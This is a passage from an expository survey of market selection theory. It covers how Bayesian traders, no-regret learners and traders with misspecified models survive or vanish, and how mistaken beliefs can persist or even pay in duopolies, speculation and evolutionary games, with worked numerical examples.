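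The 1990 noise-trader model is the extreme case of replenishment, since every generation starts with the same proportion of noise traders. Kogan and colleagues suggest it may be comforting that a market selects for accurate forecasts even while inaccurate forecasters keep arriving. The table supports this view much more for large errors than for small ones.

Entry can also bring in firms that outlast those that maximize profits. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time. Firms that follow certain other rules have a chance of lasting forever and can attract outside investment. If new firms are diverse enough, almost all the firms that remain after a long time will not have maximized profits.

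New investors may learn their beliefs from other investors rather than inherit them or acquire them by chance. Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023) model how ideas pass between investors to study which investment styles survive. An idea spread this way can gain followers faster than its existing followers lose money. The share of market wealth its followers hold then depends on how persuasive the idea is as well as how profitable it is.

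## Agents that learn: Bayesian updating, wrong model sets and no-regret algorithms

Most of the traders discussed so far kept the same belief whatever evidence they saw. Investors and trading algorithms usually revise their beliefs, so a trader who starts out wrong might correct herself before she loses her wealth. Whether she does depends on which possibilities she considers and on how fast she learns compared with her rivals.

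### Learning from a list of models

Suppose that event A has a true probability of 0.7. A Bayesian trader doesn't know this, but she has three models of how events happen, which give A probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and she starts by thinking them equally likely. Her bet on A in each period is the average of these three values, weighted by the probability she currently gives each model. She then updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule.

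A market of Kelly bettors behaves like a Bayesian, and a single Bayesian trader can be treated as such a market. This trader bets exactly like a fund that has split its money equally among three managers, one of whom always believes 0.6, one 0.7 and one 0.8. Each manager's share of the fund matches the probability she gives to that manager's belief. The odds she gives to 0.7 over 0.6 grow at the same rate as the ratio of those two managers' wealth, and reach a hundred to one after about 213 periods. Her bets approach 0.7 exponentially fast.

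The comparison also holds when the true model is not on the list. Easley and colleagues restate the standard result that a Bayesian becomes certain of the model with the lowest relative entropy, whether or not it is correct. A trader whose list is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 ends up certain of 0.8, and more data will not change that.

The limit on how far a market can fall behind one of its traders also protects a Bayesian whose list includes the truth. A third of the first trader's money starts with the manager who believes 0.7, the true probability, so her wealth never falls below a third of what she would have had if she had known the truth from the start. She therefore survives even against a fully informed rival.

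A longer list of models increases the trader's loss, but she takes that loss only once. Easley and colleagues simulated a market with this trader and another Bayesian whose list also included 0.5, and both survived. The fund comparison explains how they divide the market. If they start with equal wealth, the trader with three models ends up with four sevenths of the total, because she initially gave the true model a probability of one third and her rival gave it one quarter.

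### Regret and relative wealth

A trader may have no reliable list of models. Computer scientists have developed no-regret algorithms for such cases, and these make no assumptions about how events are generated. Regret is the gap between an agent's result and that of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per period goes to zero as the number of periods grows.

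To apply this to a market, score each trader by adding up, over all periods, the logarithm of the fraction of her wealth that she had placed on the event that happened. Call the first trader's total G₁ and the second's G₂. Prices cancel when we compare the two, so after T periods

ln(w₁/w₂) = G₁ − G₂ + ln(initial w₁/w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are their wealth. Now let H be the highest total that any fixed division of wealth would have achieved on the same events. The first trader's regret is R₁ = H − G₁ and the second's is R₂ = H − G₂. Subtracting one from the other removes H, which leaves

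ln(w₁/w₂) = R₂ − R₁ + ln(initial w₁/w₂).

If two traders start with equal wealth and later have regrets of 3 and 8, the first is e⁵ (about 148) times as rich as the second. The equation holds after any number of periods and for any betting rule.

Easley and colleagues derive a test of survival from regret. A trader vanishes if her regret exceeds some rival's by an amount that grows without limit. She survives if and only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant.

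Even a trader who knows the true probability has some regret, because the observed frequency of events rarely matches it exactly. If A happens in 74 of 100 periods, a fixed bet of 0.74 would have done slightly better than the informed trader's 0.7, and her regret is 0.39. Easley and colleagues show that her expected regret approaches (n − 1)/2, where n is the number of possible events, so with two events it levels off at about 0.5. The Bayesian with three models has at most ln 3, or about 1.1, more regret than the informed trader.

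### How a good learner can vanish

No-regret algorithms usually do worse than this. The best ones for this kind of betting have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of periods, which computer scientists consider an excellent result. Regret per period falls quickly towards zero, but survival depends on total regret, which grows without limit. A trader with logarithmic regret therefore vanishes if she competes with a Bayesian whose finite list contains the truth.

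A simple example is a trader who bets on A the fraction

(number of As so far + 1) / (number of periods so far + 2).

She needs no list of models, and her regret after T periods never exceeds ln(T + 1), even if an adversary chooses the events. If A has a constant probability of 0.7, her bets converge to 0.7, but because she has to estimate that probability, her wealth shrinks to about 1.9/√T of an informed trader's. If she and the Bayesian with three models start with equal wealth, she typically has about 6 per cent of the Bayesian's wealth after 10,000 periods and 0.6 per cent after a million.

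This decline is much slower than that of a trader with a fixed mistake, whose relative wealth shrinks exponentially. It also does not mean prices are inaccurate, because the learner and the Bayesian who displaces her end up with the same belief.

The counting rule is itself a form of Bayesian learning, because a Bayesian who starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely makes the same bets. Easley and colleagues point out that this connection is general, because a standard no-regret algorithm called exponential weights, with a common setting, is the same as Bayesian learning over all possible probabilities. So whether traders are Bayesians or no-regret learners matters less than whether they begin with a short, correct list or have to search a continuous range.

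The size of that range also matters. If a Bayesian has to estimate d numbers, her regret grows like (d/2) ln T. Blume and Easley had already shown, without using regret, that a learner with more parameters to estimate loses to one with fewer when both could learn the truth. Suppose one trader uses the counting rule, while another suspects that the chance of A depends on the previous event and so keeps separate counts for what follows an A and what follows a B. If the chance of A is always 0.7, both learn this, but the second trader has to estimate two numbers instead of one. After 10,000 periods she typically has about 4 per cent of the first trader's wealth.

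A simple model helps a trader only if it is right. In the earlier example, where A had a probability of 0.85 after an A and 0.35 after a B, the trader who keeps a single count would lose about 0.12 in log wealth per period. Her rival's extra loss from learning grows only logarithmically with time, so the rival would soon own almost all the wealth.

### Lists that leave out the truth

A Bayesian whose list of models omits the truth eventually makes the same mistaken bet in every period, so her regret grows in proportion to time. Easley and colleagues prove that her share of wealth shrinks toward zero against any no-regret learner, however small her error. This happens even if her list has values on both sides of the truth, as it did for the Bayesian who considered only 0.6 and 0.8.

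A small error can take a long time to matter, because the mistaken Bayesian settles near the truth while her rival is still learning. Easley and colleagues estimate how long she can expect to hold more than half the wealth. Let e be the error in her best model, measured for two events as the difference between its probability and the true one. Her expected regret grows by at least about 2e² per period, and her lead ends when it catches up with her rival's. This gives the following limits for small errors:

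- at most of order 1/e² periods against a rival with constant regret, such as a Bayesian with the truth on her list
- at most of order 1/e³ against a rival with logarithmic regret
- at most of order 1/e⁴ against a rival whose regret grows like √T, as the guarantee for simple gradient methods allows.

The next table applies the same reasoning to a true probability of 0.7. It assumes the mistaken Bayesian has already settled on her best model and that the two traders start with equal wealth. The rival with constant regret starts with a probability of one third on the truth, and the rival with logarithmic regret uses the counting rule.

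| Mistaken Bayesian's belief | Constant regret | Logarithmic regret | Regret of √T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 51 periods | 68 periods | 2,100 periods |
| 0.65 | 195 periods | 420 periods | 31,000 periods |
| 0.69 | 4,700 periods | 18,000 periods | 18 million periods |

With an error e of 0.01, the limit of 1/e³ is about a million periods, but the counting rule catches up in 18,000. Solving the equation directly shows that the catch-up time grows like 1/e² times the logarithm of 1/e. For a trader who bets once a day, 18,000 periods is still almost 50 years, so a rough model she can use immediately can be more useful to her than a method that eventually finds the truth.

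Easley and colleagues also simulated such a contest. The true probabilities of the two events were 0.7 and 0.3. A Bayesian considered three probabilities for the first event, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, of which 0.8 was the best. Her rival used UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a set of options and favours those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. During the first 10,000 steps, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time. Over the last 500,000 of the run's million steps, her rival held almost all of it almost all the time.

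The simulation confirms the order of events but is a poor guide to their timing. A trader using the counting rule would have caught up with a belief of 0.8 in about 45 periods on average. The UCB learner took much longer because it kept using periods to check bad options. Its options also included the right model, 0.7, so the run doesn't show how a learner without that model would have done. In another of their simulations, where a Bayesian and a UCB learner had the same list of models, including the true one, the Bayesian drove the UCB learner out.

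### Small random errors in updating

An agent whose set of models includes the true one can still fail to learn it if she updates incorrectly. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian who chooses between the true model and a false one and makes small errors in weighing new evidence against old. In each period, she is equally likely to slightly overweight the new event and underweight her accumulated evidence, or to do the reverse. The errors average zero, but her beliefs never converge, and her regret grows in proportion to time.

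This happens because the errors multiply. Suppose she is off by 10 per cent each time. The weight of her old evidence is then multiplied by 0.9 in some periods and by 1.1 in others, and one of each leaves 0.99 of the original weight. Evidence typically loses half its weight in about 138 periods. She ends up relying on recent events, so an unusual run of luck can always mislead her. With errors of 1 per cent, the halving time would be about 14,000 periods, so her memory would be much longer but still limited.

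This result depends on where the noise enters, though Easley and colleagues take it as evidence that Bayesian learning is fragile. The noise does harm because it repeatedly rescales everything the trader has already learned. If she misjudged only the weight of each new event and then kept her total intact, the errors would average out and she would still learn the truth.

### Changing probabilities and two repairs

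A Bayesian who gives old observations full weight can be slow to adapt when the probabilities change. Suppose each period's outcome is either A or B, and she considers two models. A has a probability of 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The first model is true for 200 periods, and then the second becomes true. By then she has seen about 150 As and 50 Bs, so she gives the first model odds of about 3¹⁰⁰ to one. Each B divides these odds by 3 and each A multiplies them by 3. With three Bs for every A, she needs about 200 more periods to return to even odds.

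If the market closes after 300 periods, she bets about 75 per cent of her wealth on an event with a 25 per cent chance in each of the last 100. Her final wealth is typically about 7 × 10²³ times smaller than that of a trader who switched at once. Easley and colleagues use an example with these proportions to prove that a single change can give a Bayesian trader regret proportional to the length of the market, even if both models were on her list from the start.

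They propose keeping some weight on discarded models. After each update in period t, the trader adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights so they sum to one. In the example, the second model still has a weight of at least about one in 40,000 when it becomes true, so the trader returns to even odds after about 19 periods instead of 200. If the probabilities never change, the repair adds little to her regret, because the additions shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Her regret then stays constant, as it would for an ordinary Bayesian.

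If the probabilities change a fixed number of times, her regret grows logarithmically. Easley and colleagues conclude that she can survive against no-regret learners designed for changing conditions. This conclusion should be treated with some caution because, by their own theorem, two traders with logarithmic regret can coexist only if the gap between their regrets stays bounded, and even a small difference in the coefficients would ruin one of them. The method also works only if the new probability is on her list.

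Their other repair is for lists that omit the true model. The trader bets like a Bayesian and calculates how a no-regret algorithm would have done on the same events. If the algorithm gets far enough ahead, she switches to it permanently. The required lead grows slightly faster than the square root of time, so if her list is correct, the chance that bad luck makes her switch within T periods is at most 1/T. If her list is wrong, her regret exceeds the algorithm's by at most the required lead plus a constant.

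But a lead of this size is an enormous amount of money when bets compound. Suppose the list is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the true probability is 0.7 and the market runs for a million periods. Under the trigger formula, the trader waits about 560,000 periods before she switches. By then, the no-regret algorithm would have made her richer by a factor with more than 6,800 digits. After switching, she keeps pace with a rival who used the algorithm from the start, so in theory she survives, but her share of the wealth is practically zero.

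The fund comparison suggests a simpler approach, in which a trader gives half her money to the Bayesian strategy and half to the no-regret algorithm at the start and never moves any between them. She would always have at least half the wealth that the better strategy alone would have given her, so her regret would exceed that strategy's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Her regret would be constant if her list was right and logarithmic if it was wrong, and she would not have to decide when to switch.

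### Markets where every list is wrong

So far, some trader in each market could find the truth. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, study markets where nobody can, because all the traders learn from the same incomplete list. They compare four ways of learning:

- A Bayesian updates in the usual way.
- An under-reacting trader moves only part of the way from her old probabilities to the ones Bayes' rule recommends.
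- A smoothing trader averages the under-reacting trader's most recent forecasts.
- A forgetful trader applies Bayes' rule to the latest event alone and ignores everything before it.

In one of their simulations, the list of models contains only 0.3 and 0.8, and the true probability is 0.6. The Bayesian soon becomes certain of 0.8. The under-reacting trader moves 35 per cent of the way in each update and never becomes certain of either model, so her forecasts keep moving between 0.8 and 0.6. The Bayesian's wealth disappears first. The under-reacting trader does better, but the smoothing trader, who averages ten of her forecasts, ends up with all the wealth.

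Under-reaction works for the same reason as fractional Kelly betting. The rule that moves an under-reacting trader's probabilities between models has the same mathematical form as the rule that moves wealth between fractional Kelly traders, and it also keeps both models in use when the truth lies between them. The trader has to under-react enough for this to work. In this example, a trader who moves more than about 85 per cent of the way in each update ends up as certain of 0.8 as the Bayesian. Bottazzi and colleagues prove that a trader who moves only a tiny part of the way can get extremely close to the truth if some mixture of the listed models matches it.

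If the true probability is 0.25, no mixture of 0.3 and 0.8 matches it. The Bayesian, the under-reacting trader and the smoothing trader then all settle on 0.3 and share the market, and only the forgetful trader vanishes.

The forgetful trader wins when events come in runs. Suppose A has a probability of 0.75 after an A and 0.15 after a B. All the models on the list assume a constant probability, so none of the traders can learn this pattern. But the forgetful trader starts afresh from the latest event, giving A a probability of about 0.66 after an A and 0.41 after a B. Her forecasts are crude, but they move in the right direction, and she owns nearly all the wealth in under 100 periods. If events tend to alternate instead, with A having a probability of 0.15 after an A and 0.75 after a B, the smoothing trader owns nearly all the wealth by about period 200.

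Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that no general ranking of learning rules is possible when every trader's list of models is wrong. Which traders survive depends on the kind of error in the list and on which other traders are present. The simulations show that a rule's success under one kind of error is weak evidence that it will succeed under another. But they use only two models and two events, so we can't infer from them how common each outcome would be in a real market. The surviving rule also determines the price, which can be far from the truth even after selection has finished.

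A trader survives, whatever process generates the events, if she treats the other traders' forecasting methods as her list of models and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. She is the Bayesian from Massari's survival test in the previous section, now trading in the market herself. She has to know how everyone else forecasts, and she cannot make prices more accurate than the best of them would.

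### Learning from the price and from the crowd

A trader usually can't see how others forecast, but she can see the price. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, by Pietro Dindo and Filippo Massari, considers traders who learn from the price naively. Each trader's belief is a weighted average of the market's consensus and her own fixed view. She doesn't try to work out what other traders know or why they disagree with her. With logarithmic utility, forming beliefs this way is equivalent to fractional Kelly betting.

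Such traders can make the market more accurate than any of their own views if at least two of them err in opposite directions and give the consensus enough weight. The earlier half-Kelly traders who believed 0.6 and 0.8 met both conditions. Larger errors require more weight on the consensus. Suppose the true probability is still 0.7, but the second trader's own view is 0.9, and the price is near 0.6. If she gives the price half the weight, she bets as if the probability were 0.75, and her share of the wealth recovers. If she gives it only a fifth, she bets as if the probability were 0.84, and her share shrinks toward zero. If the first trader's own view were 0.8 instead of 0.6, both traders would overestimate the probability, and learning from the price could never bring the price below 0.8.

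Dindo and Massari describe accuracy here as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If traders with opposite errors are almost certain that the consensus is right, it becomes almost exactly right. They can't rely on it completely, because then nothing would determine the price. But traders who stay close to the consensus make small bets, so they take a long time to correct a bad initial distribution of wealth.

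Innocenti and Rozzi (2026), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, find that paying attention to the crowd can help even when it affects only how people interpret their own evidence. In each period of their model, state A occurs with a fixed probability q, and state B occurs otherwise. Each of 500 agents receives a private signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. Standard agents know this figure, while the others treat each signal as either 60 or 90 per cent reliable. Overconfident agents use the higher figure for signals that support what they already believe, and underconfident agents use it for signals that contradict what they believe. Conformists choose whichever figure brings their belief closer to the population's latest average, and anti-conformists do the opposite.

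Selection in this model works through exit instead of wealth. Every ten periods, agents whose beliefs are far from q are more likely to leave, and newcomers of random types replace those who do. There are five types, so each would make up about a fifth of the population if selection had no effect. In simulations of 700 periods, with q between 0.5 and 0.9, conformists made up 38 to 43 per cent of the population. The other four types survived, with shares between 8 and 25 per cent. Among these four, underconfident agents did best when q was 0.5, and standard agents did best when q was 0.9.

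Conforming reduces the effect of an agent's own unlucky signals but exposes her to any error in the average. The average stays fairly accurate because selection removes the agents who are furthest from q. More accurate signals can make the average less accurate, because all the agents receive signals about the same state and better signals make their beliefs move together. With q at 0.9, raising signal accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent increased the average distance between the population's belief and q from 0.026 to 0.040.

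The conformists' success depends heavily on a mistake that everyone in the model makes. The agents try to work out which state has occurred, and they carry their conclusions from one period to the next as if the state never changed. But selection favours agents whose beliefs are closest to q. When q is 0.7, even a standard agent gradually becomes certain of A, so anything that holds her back from certainty makes her more accurate. Standard agents have the advantage when q is 1, because certainty is then correct.

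Innocenti and Rozzi describe this mistake openly and cite evidence that people make similar ones. But no agent in their model learns about the right quantity, q. If q is 0.7, 60 per cent of signals point to A. An agent who knew how reliable the signals were could estimate that share by counting them, then work back to q. If the model included such an agent, conformists would have to compete with someone whose error eventually disappears.

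## Mistaken beliefs that change what others do or what happens

The sixth premise of the selection argument is that holding a belief does not change events or what other agents do. This is true of a trader who bets on rain, since the bet does not affect the weather. It is not true of firms in a small market, where a firm's belief about demand affects how much it produces, which changes both the prices it sees and how much its rivals produce. A mistaken belief can therefore produce evidence that seems to support it, and is sometimes more profitable than a correct one.

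### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where agents with mistaken models end up when their actions affect what they observe. Each player has a set of models of how her actions lead to results, and the set may leave out the truth. The players are in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each has a belief that meets two conditions:

- Her strategy is the best one given that belief.
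- The belief includes only the models in her set that best fit the results of everyone's actual strategies. The best fit is the lowest relative entropy, with each action weighted by how often she takes it.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires correct beliefs in place of the second condition. The "Berk" in Berk-Nash equilibrium refers to Berk's 1966 result that a Bayesian becomes certain of the model on her list that is closest to the truth. In a game, her actions depend on her model and also affect which model is closest. Because closeness is weighted by how often she takes each action, she can also be badly wrong about actions she never takes.

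Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has such an equilibrium. The behaviour of Bayesian players may never settle down, but if it does, it settles on one of these equilibria.

In one of their examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticizes him, and then sees him perform again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But a student who did poorly usually does better the next time, and one who did well usually does worse. If the instructor criticizes every below-average performance and praises the rest, students improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise. He doesn't consider that performances return to the average without his feedback, so he concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. He starts to criticize good work too, and only the harm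 to his reputation holds him back. If that harm is 1.8 units for each standard deviation the work was above average, he ends up criticizing 84 per cent of performances.

Another example is a seller who can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. She correctly believes that demand follows a straight line, but all the slopes she considers are too flat. If she always charged 2, her best-fitting line would match her sales exactly and predict 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100. If she always charged 10, her best-fitting lines would make the low price look better. In equilibrium she charges 10 in one period out of 36, which is just enough to make the two prices look equally good to her. She keeps losing revenue in those periods because none of the lines she considers fits her sales at both prices.

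Some wrong models do no harm. Suppose someone earns 100 and pays 10 per cent tax on the first 50 and 40 per cent on the rest, 25 in total. If she fits a straight line to tax bills at incomes near 100, she is wrong about low incomes but estimates the rate on the next dollar correctly, so she works the right amount. If she instead thinks of tax as a fixed share of income, she estimates a rate of 25 per cent and works too much, because she expects to keep 75 cents of the next dollar but keeps only 60.

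### A duopoly in which an error pays

In these examples, an error harms its holder or makes no difference, but it can be profitable when the holder has a rival in the market. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) analyzes two firms that misjudge demand. The numbers here illustrate the paper's model.

Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The margin (the price minus the cost of a unit) is 12 minus their total output, and a firm's profit is its output times the margin. If both firms know this, each produces 4, the margin is 4 and each earns 16.

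Suppose one firm believes that each extra unit lowers the margin by only 0.5 instead of 1. It doesn't know the intercept, which is the margin at zero output, so it infers it from the prices it sees. When both firms produce 4, the mistaken firm sees a margin of 4 at a total output of 8 and infers an intercept of 8. It expects raising its output to 6 to reduce the margin to 3 and increase its profit to 18.

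If its rival kept producing 4, the margin would fall to 2 and the biased firm would earn only 12. But the rival's best response to an output of 6 is to produce 3. Total output is then 9, the margin is 3, and the biased firm earns 18 while its unbiased rival earns 9.

The biased firm now infers an intercept of 7.5, because 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. Given this intercept and a rival that produces 3, its best output is 7.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6, so it has no reason to change. The two firms are in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the biased firm's belief fits its data exactly. The firm would discover its error only if total output changed. At a total of 7, for example, it would expect a margin of 4 and see 5.

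The error is profitable because it happens to match the combined effect on the margin of the firm's extra output and its rival's cut. Producing 2 more units lowers the margin by 2, and the rival's cut of 1 unit raises it by 1, so the margin falls by 0.5 for each unit the biased firm adds.

A firm that knew the truth could not get this result by deciding to produce 6. Once its rival had cut back to 3, the firm could raise its profit to 20.25 by reducing its own output to 4.5. A rival that expected this would not cut back so far, and both firms would return to 4. The biased firm is committed to producing 6 because its mistaken belief keeps it from seeing that it would earn more by producing less.

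Only some errors have this effect. He and Libgober derive a general formula for the output of a biased firm that faces a rival with correct beliefs. With these numbers, the biased firm's output is 12/(2s + 1), where s is the slope it believes in.

| Believed slope | Biased firm's output | Rival's output | Biased firm's profit | Rival's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
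| 1 (correct) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

A firm profits most when it believes the slope is 0.5. A firm that overestimates the slope produces too little and earns less, while one that underestimates it too much oversupplies the market.

If both firms believe the slope is 0.5, each produces 4.8, the margin is 2.4 and each earns 11.52. That is less than the 16 each would earn if both were correct, but more than the 9 a correct firm earns against a biased one. A biased firm therefore does better than a correct one against either kind of rival. If firms copy whoever is more profitable, the error spreads until they all earn less, although their customers pay lower prices.

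These figures assume that each firm learns from a single market. He and Libgober assume that a firm meets many rivals and has to fit one intercept to all its data. If half the firms are biased, a biased firm infers an intercept of about 7.33 and earns 14.4 on average, against 12.8 for a correct firm, so the error still spreads. But the biased firm's belief no longer fits its data exactly, because the margin is about 0.22 higher than the firm predicts against a correct rival and 0.22 lower against a biased one. A firm that considered other slopes could learn the truth from this pattern.

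### Overconfident traders

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found the same kind of advantage in a financial market with two informed speculators. An overconfident trader can earn more than her rational opponent, and more than she would earn if she were rational.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit that either of two traders buys raises the price by 1. Two rational traders each buy 4 units and earn 16. An overconfident trader trusts her information too much and thinks the asset is worth 15 more than its price. She buys 6 units, her rational opponent buys only 3 because he expects her to buy so much, and they earn 18 and 9. If both are overconfident, each buys 5 and earns 10. (This holds fixed how strongly orders move the price, which would also respond to the traders' behaviour in a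 full model.)

For some parameter values in Kyle and Wang's model, the two funds therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with an overconfident trader, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both employed rational traders. Kyle and Wang conclude that overconfidence can survive in the long run.

In the simplified case, experience should be more likely to correct the overconfident trader's belief than the biased firm's, because she expects a profit of 36 on her 6 units and makes only 18, while the firm makes exactly the profit it predicts. The trader's advantage lasts only if she keeps explaining away her disappointing results, or if the fund replaces her with someone equally overconfident when she stops.

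### When a wrong model can invade a correct population

He and Libgober ask more generally when a mistaken model can spread. In their framework, nearly everyone starts with a correct model, and a few entrants have a different one. People meet in random pairs to play a game, can tell which group their opponent belongs to, and learn from all their matches. A model spreads if the people who hold it earn higher true payoffs on average. The correct model is "evolutionarily fragile" against an entrant model if the entrants earn more in every equilibrium whenever they are rare enough.

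The main result compares what players with correct models earn against each other with the Stackelberg payoff, which is what a player could earn by committing to an action first and letting her opponent respond. In the duopoly, these payoffs are 16 and 18. Some wrong model can invade if players with correct models earn less than the Stackelberg payoff in at least one of the games they might face, and the results of play reveal which game it is. If nobody's payoff depends on what others do, no wrong model can invade.

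The invading model that He and Libgober construct is an illusion of control. A player who holds it thinks results depend only on her own action, but the result she expects from each action is the one that follows when her opponent best-responds. In the duopoly, she would believe the margin is 6 minus half her own output, and so would produce 6.

A fixed belief like this works in one game but may fail badly in another. Suppose half of all markets are strong, with an intercept of 12, and half are weak, with an intercept of 6, and firms stay in each market long enough to learn from its prices. A firm with correct beliefs earns 16 in strong markets and 4 in weak ones. A firm that believes the slope is 0.5 and infers the intercept earns 18 and 4.5. A firm that is certain the intercept is 7.5 also earns 18 in strong markets, but in weak ones it produces 7.5 units, sells them below cost and loses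 11.25.

This is why an invading model may have to permit inference. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, in which players either win or lose. Players with correct beliefs win 30 per cent of the time in one game and 40 per cent in the other, or 35 per cent on average. An entrant with a fixed belief can average at most 32.5 per cent, but one who infers from results which of two mistaken beliefs to hold averages 40 per cent. Inference is necessary only when the games differ enough. If the slope of demand were 1 in half the markets and 1.001 in the rest, a fixed belief in a slope of 0.5 would still beat the correct model.

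The entrants' model must also exclude the truth. If it only adds wrong possibilities to the correct ones, there is always an equilibrium in which the entrants learn the truth and earn the same as everyone else.

Learning can also change which errors are profitable. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), He and Libgober study firms that receive private information about demand and misjudge how similar their rivals' information is. Firms that overestimate the similarity earn more than firms that judge it correctly if they also have to learn from prices how strongly output affects the margin. If they already know the strength of that effect, the same error makes them earn less.

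Whether an error helps the people who make it can depend on how many share it. He and Libgober describe a game in which two partners each invest 1 or 2. In one numerical example, each earns 2 if both invest 1 and 2.5 if both invest 2. If they differ, the partner who invests less earns 3 and the other earns 0.5. Biased players overestimate how much joint investment raises productivity, and more so when they have seen less investment. When biased players are rare, they mostly meet correct players, who always invest 1. Their estimate is then so high that they invest 2 even with correct players, and they earn 0.5. When biased players are common, they mostly see high investment, so their estimate is lower. They then invest 2 with each other and 1 with correct players, so they average about 2.5, while a correct player among them earns 2.

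An error can also make a whole population richer, unlike the duopoly error, which makes everyone poorer as it spreads. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Their combined payoff grows each time someone continues, but if one player continues and the other then stops, the first earns less than she would have by stopping. Players with correct beliefs reason backwards from the last move and stop at once. "Analogy" reasoners assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn, so they continue almost to the end.

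The average payoffs below are for a game with ten turns, a gain of 1 per turn, and a loss of 2 for the player whose opponent stops next.

| | Against a correct player | Against an analogy reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct player | 0 | 5.5 |
| Analogy reasoner | 3 | 4.5 |

Each type does better when the other is common, so neither takes over. The population settles at three quarters analogy reasoners, and everyone earns about 4.1 on average instead of 0. He and Libgober also consider a version where the player who stops takes everything. In that version, correct players earn more at every mix of the two types, and the analogy reasoners disappear.

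These results show that profitable errors exist, but not that the errors people actually make are profitable. The illusion of control is profitable because He and Libgober built the best commitment for each game into it. They acknowledge that their framework does not explain which errors appear in the first place.

### What happens when rivals do not respond

The main objection to these results is that the error often helps those who hold it only because rivals notice its effects and adapt. Suppose that in the duopoly, correct firms meet a different rival each time and cannot tell which ones are biased. Since almost all their rivals are correct, they produce 4 every time. A biased firm then settles on an output of 5.33 and earns 14.2, less than the 16 that correct firms earn from one another, and the error dies out. The overconfident trader also loses her advantage if her opponent takes her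 for a rational trader. He then buys 4 units, and she buys 5.5 and earns 13.75.

He and Libgober prove a general version of this. If everyone faces the same game, observes how others play, and cannot tell the groups apart, no entrant can earn more than people with the correct model. They expect their main results to hold if players recognize their opponents often enough.

To meet this condition, a rival only has to see that the biased firm's output is high and adjust. It does not have to know anything about the firm's belief. Two firms that compete in the same market for years would probably do this, but strangers who meet once could not. The advantage can also exist in markets with more than two firms. With ten firms that all adjust, each earns 1.19 if all have correct beliefs, but if one firm instead believes the slope is 0.5, that firm earns 2.

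The result also depends on which firms selection compares. When the rival keeps its output at 4, the biased firm's profit of 14.2 is below what correct firms earn elsewhere, but its rival earns only 10.7. Both sell at the same margin, so the firm that produces more earns more. If survival depends on wealth relative to that one rival, as in Alchian's race against actual competitors, the biased firm still wins.

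When others do not respond strategically, correct agents do at least as well as mistaken ones in the long run, unless the data are not enough to tell the truth from the error. He and Libgober connect this to Blume and Easley's results, in which each trader takes prices as given. Even without strategic responses, a mistake may persist, because correcting it partially can be worse than not correcting it at all.

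In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a population of agents who all face the same decision, where no agent's payoff depends on what the others do. Each generation learns from the previous one's results, and models spread when they lead to better actions. Later, a few agents, called mutants, begin to consider more possibilities than everyone else.

If the wider set of models does not fit the existing data any better, the mutants have no reason to act differently, and the old behaviour can continue. A mistaken belief therefore resists every such expansion of the set, even one that adds the truth, if its holders perfectly predict the results of their own actions. Adding the truth overturns an existing model that fits imperfectly and leads to a suboptimal action.

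A model closer to the truth may still die out. In an example from Fudenberg and Lanzani, people work too hard because they think a progressive tax is flat. A mutant, who holds a new model, allows for the possibility that rates rise with income, but all her data come from people whose incomes are near the threshold where a much higher rate begins. She concludes that rates rise steeply at every income and works too little. This leaves her worse off than the people who believe the tax is flat, so her model disappears even though it fits the data better.

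They also slightly change the range of slopes in the example of the seller who can charge 2 or 10. The example then has many equilibria, in which between 1 in 36 and 1 in 8 sellers charge the less profitable high price. If more than 3 per cent do, the most puzzling fact in the data is how little they sell. Mutants respond by estimating a steeper slope, switch to the low price and prosper, so selection removes the larger error. At 1 in 36, the most puzzling fact is how much the other sellers sell at the low price. Mutants then raise their estimate of overall demand, charge 10 and fail, so the smaller error persists.

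A mistaken belief is easier to remove when the people who share it have different preferences, because they take different actions and their combined results are more informative. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that closed groups of similar people are therefore more likely to keep mistaken beliefs.

### When wealth determines which belief is right

Beliefs can also change the events that traders bet on, much as a widely held forecast of rising prices can push prices up. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) extends market selection to economies where the probability of an event depends on how wealth is divided among traders. These traders gain and lose wealth as Kelly bettors do, but the true probability changes as wealth moves, so nobody can say in advance whose belief has the lower relative entropy.

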